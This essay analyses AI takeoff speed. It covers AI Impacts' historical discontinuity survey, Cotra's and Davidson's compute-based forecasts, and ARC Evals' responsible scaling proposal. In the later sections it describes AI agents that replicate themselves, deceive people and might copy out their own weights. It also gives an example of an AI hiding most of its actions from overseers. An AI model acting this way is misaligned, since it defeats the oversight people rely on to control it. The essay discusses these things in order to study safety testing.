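AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 contained at least one large discontinuity, of a hundred years or more. In total there were 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them large. They came from 63 events, since one event can break several records. The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust. Fourteen of those were large, and they came from ten events.

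| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
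| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

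The George Washington Bridge is the easiest of the jumps to check. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, reports that the record for a suspension span rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. Two years later, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres.

Many famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of a noisy trend. Particle accelerators, the bandwidth of transatlantic cables, and chess programs between 1984 and 2018 all improved smoothly. AlexNet, the neural network that did so well in the 2012 ImageNet image-labelling contest, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend had lasted just two years.

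### Where the jumps happened

Four of the ten events were faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how the 1919 flight could be so far ahead of ships when aeroplanes had been improving gradually. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years before they had the range to cross, and when they did, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

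The ballistic missile followed the same pattern. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. That speed was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have seen this jump coming.

Jumps were also more common in things that mattered less. AI Impacts found a large discontinuity in 11 of the 16 trends it classed as product features, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends in overall product performance, such as the amount of cotton one worker gins in a day. The transatlantic records fit this pattern. While shipping lines were competing for the Blue Riband, the title for the fastest passenger liner, the record rose in small, frequent steps. In the age of aeroplanes, people cared less about the record and the steps were bigger.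 AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that jumps occur where people pay less attention.

Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it. If it is right, a developer whose new model does unexpectedly well on a dangerous task should expect the next model to improve quickly and should test that model sooner.

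### From ships and bombs to AI

Grace gives the base rate in several forms, which lead to quite different expectations. A trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years on average, so the chance of one in a given trend over the next twenty years would be about 2%. Such discontinuities also made up 1.4% of all new data points, so ten new records would have about a 13% chance of including at least one, and new records come much more often in AI than they did in cathedral building. They also accounted for about 14% of all progress. This figure is probably the most useful for a question like "will AI reach human level in a sudden jump?", because it estimates how likely any given level of progress is to be reached that way.

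These rates are higher than AI Impacts had expected. In its 2018 page on AGI, AI Impacts described the base rate for all technologies as extremely low, and it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years. Two years later, Grace wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that there were few. Christiano's essay came out before this revision, so the full results favoured his side slightly less than the ones available to him.

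The 2018 page also covers eleven arguments that AI in particular will advance in a sudden jump. Its replies to the arguments about chimpanzees, single insights and self-improvement are close to Christiano's. Another argument is that once someone has built one AGI, they can cheaply run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers overnight, but each copy replaces an audio player that was only slightly worse.

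When a technology crosses a threshold that makes it much more useful, its value for money need not jump. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets went just over 500 metres a second, and manufacturers could currently reach only 100. They would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun, so when it appeared it would be far better but also far more expensive. AI Impacts offered this as a theoretical argument and cited the cost of nuclear weapons in support. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds a simpler reason to expect smooth progress on the measures people care about most: people search hard for ways to improve them, and there are many small improvements to find.

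AI Impacts was probably too quick to dismiss the argument from uneven skills. To replace a human at some job, an AI has to be good enough at every part of it, and by then it will be much better than a human at some parts. A car that can safely drive itself might be far better than any person at noticing bicycles. In 2018 AI Impacts replied that new kinds of system often replace old ones and yet large discontinuities are rare, so uneven skills cannot often cause them. It allowed that it might have missed a pattern of such cases. The transatlantic flight looks like one, since aeroplanes needed enough range to cross the ocean before their speed mattered, and ships could not use that speed in the meantime.

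A dangerous capability could easily develop this way. An AI that can do nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be of little use to an attacker, and by the time it learns the tenth, it may already do the other nine better than any human expert. A developer that tests only for complete attacks would then see a jump, but one that tests each step separately could anticipate it, as someone following rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have.

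The survey is also relevant to the worry that skills few developers deliberately train will improve abruptly. In AI Impacts' terms, a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen is more like a feature than a measure of overall performance, and the survey found far more discontinuities in features. Applying that finding to dangerous skills is an extrapolation, since the researchers did not study them.

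Nuclear weapons are the most alarming case, and AI resembles them only in part. Grace lists four things that might explain the jump. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, they received a sudden and massive investment, people learned they were possible only when it was already worth building them on a huge scale, and they depended on a critical mass. AI has also had huge investment, but over many years and in public, with weaker products on sale throughout. Investment may not have caused the nuclear jump, though. A bomb that works only after an enormous outlay isn't worth funding a little each year, and AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the government may have spent so much, roughly 1% of the country's 1943 output over a few years, because it could already see a large natural jump ahead.

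Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile has nothing to do with how much better bombs became, as Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. AI Impacts likewise attributed the jump in explosive power mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not directly to the chain reaction. The survey therefore gives no evidence for or against his claim that self-improvement has a threshold.

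### How much the counts can bear

The researchers picked trends because they suspected a jump, so the sample is heavily skewed towards jumps. They acknowledge this repeatedly, and offer their figures only as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. However, they may have missed jumps in some trends because they studied them for only a short period. A random sample of trends would avoid the selection bias, but good historical data is rarely available, and Grace left that for later.

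The choice of measure matters even more. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* says the researchers chose a message of 140 characters "somewhat arbitrarily". By that measure, the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. But the cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. Grace calculates that at that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was no improvement for messages that long.

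Whether something counts as a jump can also depend on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a fixed date. Extending that curve would have put the *Great Eastern* only 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of about 400, and the warships would have had no discontinuities. This matters for AI because world output over the past 10,000 years also fits a hyperbola, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out. Economic growth that would look like a sharp break from an exponential trend might be roughly in line with a hyperbolic one.

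Much of the old data is poor. Two obscure cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts warns that this could easily reflect ignorance of what came before them. For Atlantic crossings between Columbus and 1841, the fastest trips AI Impacts could find came from a database of more than 36,000 slave voyages. Only three set records, and those were such outliers that they may be errors, so AI Impacts did not look for discontinuities in that period. Its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) has carried a notice since January 2023 that it contains uncorrected errors, which probably don't change its conclusion. Grace wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if the list of ten events changed by one or two, but she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

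Another problem is that a discontinuity is a jump in level, and a technology can speed up dramatically without one. When jet cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour each year to 164, yet the researchers found no discontinuity of even ten years against the overall linear trend. They found some moderate ones only when they split the record into several shorter trends. In 2018 AI Impacts acknowledged that an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, would not strictly be a discontinuity either, although it might feel like one to people living through it. A low rate of discontinuities should therefore do little to reassure someone who worries about a continuous but very fast takeoff.

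A jump in a measure does not necessarily mean a jump in consequences. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years, never filled its holds, and ended up laying telegraph cables. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but only with small payloads and without much accuracy. The printing press changed Europe without producing a clear jump in the number of books. Its main effect was to shorten the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43. This is a problem for policies built on test scores, because a leap on a test may mean very little, and a dangerous change may not appear as a leap on any test the developer runs.

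### What the survey contributed to the debate

For a while few people argued back. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, wrote that Christiano and AI Impacts had both published forceful criticisms of the arguments for fast takeoff 14 months earlier, and that he had seen neither a convincing reply nor one longer than a comment from an established researcher. The longer this lasted, he said, the less likely he thought it was that the fast side was right. This inference is reasonable, but he also asked whether people simply lacked the time or motivation to write. Yudkowsky's long commentary appeared in 2021. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* disputes some observers' claim that AI safety researchers had changed their basic assumptions, and argues that they had only become less confident in a specifically discontinuous takeoff.

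In the short post that accompanied his 2018 essay, Christiano directed readers to AI Impacts "on the same topic". The historical track record he claimed there for his argument agrees well with what AI Impacts had found by then. He did not say he got the claim from AI Impacts, and a well-read person could have reached it alone.

There is no known evidence that the people who wrote the 2023 scaling policies used the survey. They could have picked up its general message, that technology seldom jumps, from Christiano or others in the field. But its numbers would not have helped them much in deciding how often to test a model, because the researchers recorded only discontinuities of ten years or more, and a developer that tests every few months could be surprised by a jump of a single year's progress. A chess program in 2008 was about four years ahead of the trend, which Grace thought eye-catching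 in such a smooth graph, but that is well below the ten-year threshold. Grace listed the distribution of these smaller steps among the questions AI Impacts might study.

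## The quantitative models: takeoff calculated from training compute

Two reports from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, estimated the timing of AI progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford enough computation to train an AI that would transform the economy. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson extended her method to estimate how long the final stage of that progress would last.

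### Cotra's date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) asks how much computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. TAI here means AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. The project came out of discussions with Christiano and with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, but Cotra wrote that her conclusions were her own.

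Nobody had trained such a system, so she looked to biology for a yardstick. She considered six hypotheses. One starts from the computation evolution performed in producing humans, one from what a brain performs during a lifetime of learning, and one from the size of the human genome. She gave most weight to the other three, which assume that a transformative model would need about as much computation per second as a human brain and would otherwise resemble existing neural networks. Her formula is:

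training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own thinking. She centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. She centred it on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of connections in a human brain. K and α describe how much more training data the model needs as P grows. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much thinking the model must do before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

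H was her biggest source of uncertainty. A customer-service model might get useful feedback on almost every word, while a model that needs abilities that natural selection shaped over generations might get it only after years. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so the longest horizon is more than 30 million times the shortest. Her median requirement therefore runs from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. According to *grokking bioanchors*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, she also gave a 10% probability that all the biological anchors are far too low.

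To turn a requirement into a date, she projected three trends. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's study, lists them: spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of American output, the computation that a dollar buys also doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Each trend amounts to growth of roughly 28% a year. Because the three quantities multiply together, their growth rates add up to about 84%. These are continuous rates, so the product grows tenfold every 2.7 years.

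Cotra's median requirement was about 10³⁵ FLOP, and the largest known training run in July 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴. The difference is about 10.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which would take roughly 29 years to cover at that pace, until 2051. Her *two year update on my personal ai timelines* gives a similar median for the 2020 report, about 2050, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

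The date now looks too late. A later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her with predicting the current boom and with seeing that larger models would keep improving, but its author no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. Most participants in the debate now expect AGI somewhere between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Her framework is still usable if the date is wrong, because it combines a compute requirement with some trends, and anyone can replace either. But it forecasts only a single endpoint, so a developer can't use it to tell how much warning there will be beforehand.

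### Davidson's question

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added an earlier threshold, AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. He asked how many years would pass between that point and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, and he weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable, organisations could adapt to it within a year if they made it a priority, and enough chips exist to replace everyone doing the task.

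Davidson admitted that the starting point was fairly arbitrary. If it were set at 5%, a single success such as driverless cars could be enough to reach it, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. AI that could do 20% of cognitive work would add around $10 trillion a year to world output, since workers receive about half of the roughly $100 trillion total. He thought that AI at the end point would very likely be able to permanently disempower humanity. The Centre for the Governance of AI hosted him to present a draft in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, so the argument was circulating six months before the first scaling policies.

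The core of the method is an identity:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" is the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to those of 2020. As in Cotra's projection, the growth rates of the three factors add. The length of takeoff is then a distance divided by a speed, where the distance is the extra effective compute that separates the two kinds of AI:

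years of takeoff ≈ effective-compute gap ÷ average yearly growth in effective compute

### How wide is the gap?

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's median, because replacing all cognitive work is harder than transforming the economy. He estimated that AI able to perform 20% of tasks would take 10³² FLOP. The gap is four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

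His evidence for a wide gap came partly from language models. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and after trying both models he guessed that two more improvements of that size, or a 90,000-fold increase in total, would cross the gap. Horizon length is another reason to expect a wide gap. If AI can do a fifth of human work after training on ten-second problems, but needs month-long problems for the rest, that difference alone multiplies the training requirement by more than 100,000.

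Human brains suggest a narrower gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* draws on studies in which a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 such increases, or some 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes about a hundred times as much compute, a gap of only two orders of magnitude. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a weak correlation. Davidson also noted that it ignores how uneven AI is, since a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and a person with an IQ of 45 can't. He expected early AI to be far ahead of people at some tasks and useless at others, which widens the gap again.

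The practical difficulty of automating half a job has the opposite effect. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, every job uses 90 of them, and firms can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks one at a time, firms will begin to automate almost all jobs at about the same time, shortly before AI can do them completely. AI would then have little visible effect on economic statistics until quite late, as with the transatlantic aeroplane.

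### How fast would developers cross it?

Davidson assumed that governments and companies would "wake up" to AI's value once 6% of tasks were automated, and would then invest in AI about as fast as they could. He described his estimates of that pace, taken from the *Takeoff speeds report*, as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

| Quantity after the wake-up | Best guess | Evidence |
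|---|---|---|
| Growth in world spending on computation | 22% a year | Growth of chip makers, wartime munitions output, time to build a chip factory |
| Growth in spending on hardware research | 17% a year | American research budgets after 1945, research at chip companies |
| Growth in spending on software research | 25% a year | Recent growth in AI research |
| Doublings of hardware efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research | 5.2 | Graphics chips, 2006–2022 |
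| Doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research | 1.25 | Half the rate measured in image recognition |

The last two rows give r, the return to research, which economists use to describe how ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of all the research ever done improves the technology by r doublings, but each successive doubling of research takes twice as much work as the last. For software, the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, a growth rate of 52%, while research spending grew at something like 20%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson halved this figure because Cotra had argued that progress is quicker on an established benchmark than on something nobody has ever done. If he had kept 2.5, full automation would have arrived about three years sooner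 in his model.

A developer can also devote more of the world's existing chips to one training run. In 2022 the largest run could have grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before it reached 10% of the world's computing capacity, which Davidson considered a realistic maximum. He expected that factor to shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030. Until the largest run reaches the maximum, its effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and afterwards by about 0.4. (His summary describes the share of chips as tripling every year but gives a rate of 72%, which is only a doubling. The 0.7 figure fits the lower rate.) At these rates, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes around eight years to cross.

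If one actor bought most of a year's output from Nvidia or the chip manufacturer TSMC, it could train a model 100 times larger than any before and cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in a single run. Davidson pointed out that scaling up early makes such a jump less likely, because it uses up the room for scaling while AI is still weak. OpenAI's sympathisers made the same point about spare computing power to defend building AGI soon. But Davidson added that larger runs today might also draw everyone's attention to AI sooner and leave less time for safety work.

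### Research that speeds itself up

So far people have done all the research. The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation at the centre of Davidson's study, lets AI take over a rising share of it. In its simplest form, the amount of research done in a year is

research = L¹⁻ᶠ × Cᶠ

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. When f is 0, only people matter, and when f is 1, only computation does. Effective compute is growing at about 100% a year, so once f reaches a quarter, AI adds about 25% a year to the growth of software research, as much as the growth in human researchers would. The *Takeoff speeds report* warns that bottlenecks would push this point somewhat later.

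More effective compute speeds up research in two ways. It allows larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more kinds of tasks, and it runs more copies of AI on the tasks AI can already do. The additional research leads to better chips and algorithms, which increase effective compute further.

People slow the process down as long as some tasks still need them. If AI does half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and output at least doubles. Davidson thought output would rise at most about eightfold, even with unlimited AI workers, because the human half would limit the total. If AI does a share f of the tasks, his model gives a gain between 1/(1 − f) and 1/(1 − f)³. When AI does three quarters of the tasks, the gain is between 4 and 64 times.

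Once AI can do everything, whether progress speeds up depends on r, the return to software research. Suppose AI does all of this research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of cumulative research takes one year. If r is 1.25, software is then 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips run 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work but takes only ten months. The one after that takes eight and a half months, and the infinite series of doublings takes a little over six years in total. If r is 2.5, the total is about a year and a half. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress gradually slows.

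The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the term "software singularity" for the case where r is above 1, although in practice returns would fall as software approached its physical limits. Davidson's simulations drew r from a range of 0.8 to 5. The measurements therefore allow both an explosion, if r is above 1, and a fizzle, if r is below 1, though most of the range favours an explosion.

The year in this example is also very generous. He estimated that doubling software efficiency might take 4 million researcher-years by the time AI can do all cognitive work, but a developer could run 100 million AI researchers on a modest share of its chips. He put the first doubling at about a month, though dividing the first number by the second gives two weeks. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow this down.

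### A gap crossed twice

For example, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude at half an order of magnitude a year takes eight years without help from AI.

In a hypothetical example, the gap has four equal parts, and AI does 20% of research tasks during the first, 40% during the second, 60% during the third and 80% during the last. The whole process speeds up by the smallest amount in Davidson's formula, 1/(1 − f).

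| Effective compute | Tasks automated | Speed-up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² to 10³³ FLOP | 20% | 1.25 | 19 months |
| 10³³ to 10³⁴ FLOP | 40% | 1.67 | 14 months |
| 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOP | 60% | 2.5 | 10 months |
| 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ FLOP | 80% | 5 | 5 months |

The crossing now takes four years. This sketch leaves out diminishing returns, the growing number of AI workers, and the fact that research is only one source of growth. The full simulation includes all three, and in it automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

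Effective compute passes through the same values in both versions, and AI acquires the same abilities in the same order. A developer that tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, the interval Anthropic chose in 2023, would complete six rounds of tests in either version. The rounds are more than 14 months apart at constant speed, but only three months apart on the last leg of the accelerating version. If the developer needs six months to protect its model weights against theft, a warning one round ahead gives it enough time at constant speed but only half the time it needs on that last leg.

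Setting the interval between tests by effective compute is better than setting it by the calendar because the number of warnings stays the same however fast progress becomes. But it doesn't give anyone more time to act on them. The number of warnings depends on the width of the gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. A gap of eight orders of magnitude of effective compute has room for thirteen rounds of tests, and a gap of one order of magnitude has room for a single round.

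### About three years, with a wide spread

Davidson arrived at his estimate in stages. The simple calculation without automated research gives eight years. The full simulation adds some delays that the simple calculation ignores, which raises the estimate to about twelve years. Including AI's help with the research reduces it to about five. He then ran the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges, redrawing any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This narrowed the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In these runs he also allowed for the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work, and the median fell to about three years.

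Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on a related site gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and full automation in 2045, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in the published report. These differences are much smaller than the spread between runs.

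| Share of cases with a shorter takeoff | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

His own estimate has a wider spread because he adjusted the simulation's results by eye for things it leaves out. He made slow takeoffs slower, since developers need time to gather data and deploy new systems. He also raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year from about 15% to roughly 25%, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capability. More than half of that 25% comes from runs in which progress has no jumps.

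In these very short takeoffs, the gap is usually narrow and a much larger share of the world's chips can still go into one training run. In others, AI has already automated much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

The training requirement affected takeoff speed even more than the gap did. When Davidson reran the simulation with a median requirement of around 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and one run in ten took less than six months. Anyone who now thinks Cotra's date was much too late because the requirement was too high should therefore also expect a shorter takeoff than the headline figure. For a fixed requirement, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because weak AI that can help with research arrives earlier.

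The time available to respond to danger is probably also shorter than three years. Davidson observed that AI capable of giving a clear warning probably arrives after the 20% mark, while AI capable of killing everyone probably arrives before the 100% mark. People would also notice a warning later than AI first became capable of giving one. He called this point very important but didn't quantify it. He expected the step from full automation to AI far beyond human ability to take less than a year.

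On these results, Christiano's output test is about as likely to be met as not. Christiano guessed that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. The *Takeoff speeds report* forecasts a couple of doublings that take a third or a quarter as long, and gives more than a 20% chance that one takes less than an eighth as long. Davidson presented his study partly as a reply to Christiano. He thought Christiano was probably right that takeoff would be continuous, but that it might still be very fast.

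### Smooth by assumption

These models assume a smooth curve. Davidson listed among his assumptions that AI improves continuously as developers add research and computation, and the *Takeoff speeds report* treats automation as a process without discrete jumps. It draws the curve between 20% and 100% of tasks using what he called a "pretty hacky" extrapolation. The framework also assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, which rules out a missing insight that computation can't replace. Yudkowsky's objections are mostly about such insights, so Davidson's simulations give people who agree with him no reason to change their minds. Nor are the simulations independent support for Christiano's premise.

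Davidson found the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing, but he put the chance of a substantial jump around the human range at about 6%, defining "substantial" by the same ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used.

Individual abilities can appear suddenly even when the total share of tasks AI can do rises smoothly. Davidson borrowed an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood. Arithmetic and chess lie on low ground, while art and science are mountains. The water rises steadily, but any particular spot is dry one day and submerged the next. In the model, AI either can or can't do each basic task, and the overall share rises smoothly only because the tasks need different amounts of computation. Helping someone make a pathogen involves a handful of tasks, and the model doesn't imply that a developer would see this ability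 emerge gradually. Davidson said the framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception.

Training runs also grow in discrete jumps. Even if capability rises smoothly with effective compute, a developer that trains a model 100 times larger than its last one skips the capability levels in between. It can avoid this only by taking smaller steps or by testing the model at several points during the run.

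Using more computation after training can have a similar effect. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to each mathematics problem and picking the best improved a model's score as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought the extra computation after training could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. A developer that counts only the computation used in training would miss this improvement.

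### Later models

Davidson considered his treatment of investment one of the main weaknesses of the work. Spending in his model accelerates because he assumed a wake-up, without calculating whether AI companies would profit from the spending. He also left out most of the delays between inventing something and using it.

*GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, keeps the feedback from hardware and software research but adds a cost to quickly expanding production of chips and other equipment. Doubling a year's spending then buys less than twice as many new factories. These adjustment costs mainly affect the feedback that depends on manufacturing, and do much less to stop a takeoff driven by algorithms, because software improvements can run on existing chips.

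Users of *GATE* can set the returns to research, the limits on hardware efficiency, how far AI and human work depend on each other, and how much computation full automation requires. These include most of the parameters that affected Davidson's results most. The later model gives a better account of how physical investment holds AI back, but its users still have to decide whether r is above 1 and how much computation is enough for full automation.

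## ARC Evals' 2023 concept: from gradual growth to a rule to test and pause

Davidson's estimates for the length of takeoff ran from about four months to twenty years, which is too wide a range to plan around. ARC Evals proposed a rule that a developer could follow without knowing how long takeoff would last. In October 2023, a month after publishing the proposal, the group revised the text because some readers worried that people would see such policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if the world could achieve one.

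The aim is to keep protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have. ARC Evals put each of the five components as a question for the developer:

- **Limits:** Which specific observations would show that it is unsafe, or might well be unsafe, to continue scaling?
- **Protections:** Which of the current protective measures are necessary to contain catastrophic risks?
- **Evaluation:** How will the developer promptly catch early warning signs that a model is reaching a limit?
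- **Response:** If a model passes a limit and protections can't improve quickly, is the developer prepared to pause and to handle the dangerous model with enough caution?
- **Accountability:** How can outsiders check that the developer is keeping its commitments, criticise them, and be sure that nobody changes the policy in a rushed or opaque way?

The question about evaluation is the closest the post comes to a forecast, because a developer can catch warning signs early only if the signs appear early.

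### Two examples

ARC Evals thought that someone with enough biology expertise could probably already build a dangerous bioweapon and perhaps cause a pandemic. A language model would increase the danger by giving more people that expertise. If a developer couldn't reliably stop its users from getting such help, it would have to stop all use of the model, even by its own staff. But the same model would probably also be very good at medical research, so a developer that could prevent misuse and theft could keep offering it.

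The other example was "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. ARC Evals imagined a rogue state or terrorist group releasing such agents as a new kind of computer worm that could trick people as well as exploit software flaws. The worms could grow to millions of copies and commit cybercrime on a scale that is currently impossible. They might be impractical to shut down if even a few humans supported them. A developer whose model had this ability would need security good enough to stop outsiders from stealing the weights, and possibly to stop the model from copying them out itself. Without that security, the developer would have to confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

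ARC Evals also considered AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly reach that point. Adequate protection against such AI might require advances in basic science that take an unpredictable amount of time, so a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

### The premises behind the rule

ARC Evals never set out its reasoning as a list of assumptions, but the rule can prevent a catastrophe only if all of these are true:

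1. A weaker form of a dangerous capability appears before a form that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Tests can detect the weaker form.
3. Developers run the tests often enough to find the weaker form before they build the catastrophic one.
4. After the warning there is enough time to improve protections or stop, and the developer uses it.

Continuous takeoff supports the claim that weaker forms come first almost by definition, but the support is incomplete. Christiano's 2018 essay was about the overall usefulness of AI, which can rise smoothly even when a single skill appears abruptly, as in Davidson's picture of a rising flood.

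Continuity partly supports the claim about the frequency of tests. If capabilities rise smoothly, some interval between tests is short enough, which wouldn't be true if a model could go from harmless to catastrophic in one step. But continuity doesn't determine how short the interval has to be. Suppose a test can first detect a skill in models with half the effective compute at which the skill becomes dangerous. The developer then has a window one doubling wide. If it tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, its tests are two doublings apart, so it has about an even chance of missing the window. If the test could detect the skill at an eighth of the dangerous level, the window would be three doublings wide and at least one round of tests would always fall inside it.

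Continuity does not show that tests can detect the weaker form. A model can improve smoothly while its testers fail to find the prompts or tools that bring out its abilities. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that can hide 95% of its actions, and behaves well because it expects to be caught, is consistent with a continuous takeoff.

Continuity also doesn't guarantee time to respond, because a continuous takeoff can be very fast in calendar time. Christiano's slow takeoff would help because it puts years between weaker and stronger systems. Even a developer that has enough time might not use it. ARC Evals suggested that a policy could let a developer keep scaling if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the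 authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

ARC Evals' own doubts were mostly about the tests. It wrote that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. It did not express similar doubt about whether such signs would appear.

### Christiano states the premise

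Christiano did discuss that question a month later, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He thought a very good policy, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in the risk from AI, because "we will probably have stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before something catastrophic happens". Developers could then either manage the risk or pause once their protections were more clearly inadequate.

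One commenter found the tenfold figure wild, arguing that much depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe and that even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. Christiano replied that very good policies would effectively require a much longer pause if the problem turned out to be extremely difficult. He said the figure reflected the probability of getting evidence of danger and difficulty before a catastrophe, assuming a very good implementation. A tenfold reduction would prevent nine catastrophes out of ten, so he must have thought that roughly nine in ten would come after convincing evidence. The commenter ended up at a reduction of about 1.25 times, which would prevent one in five.

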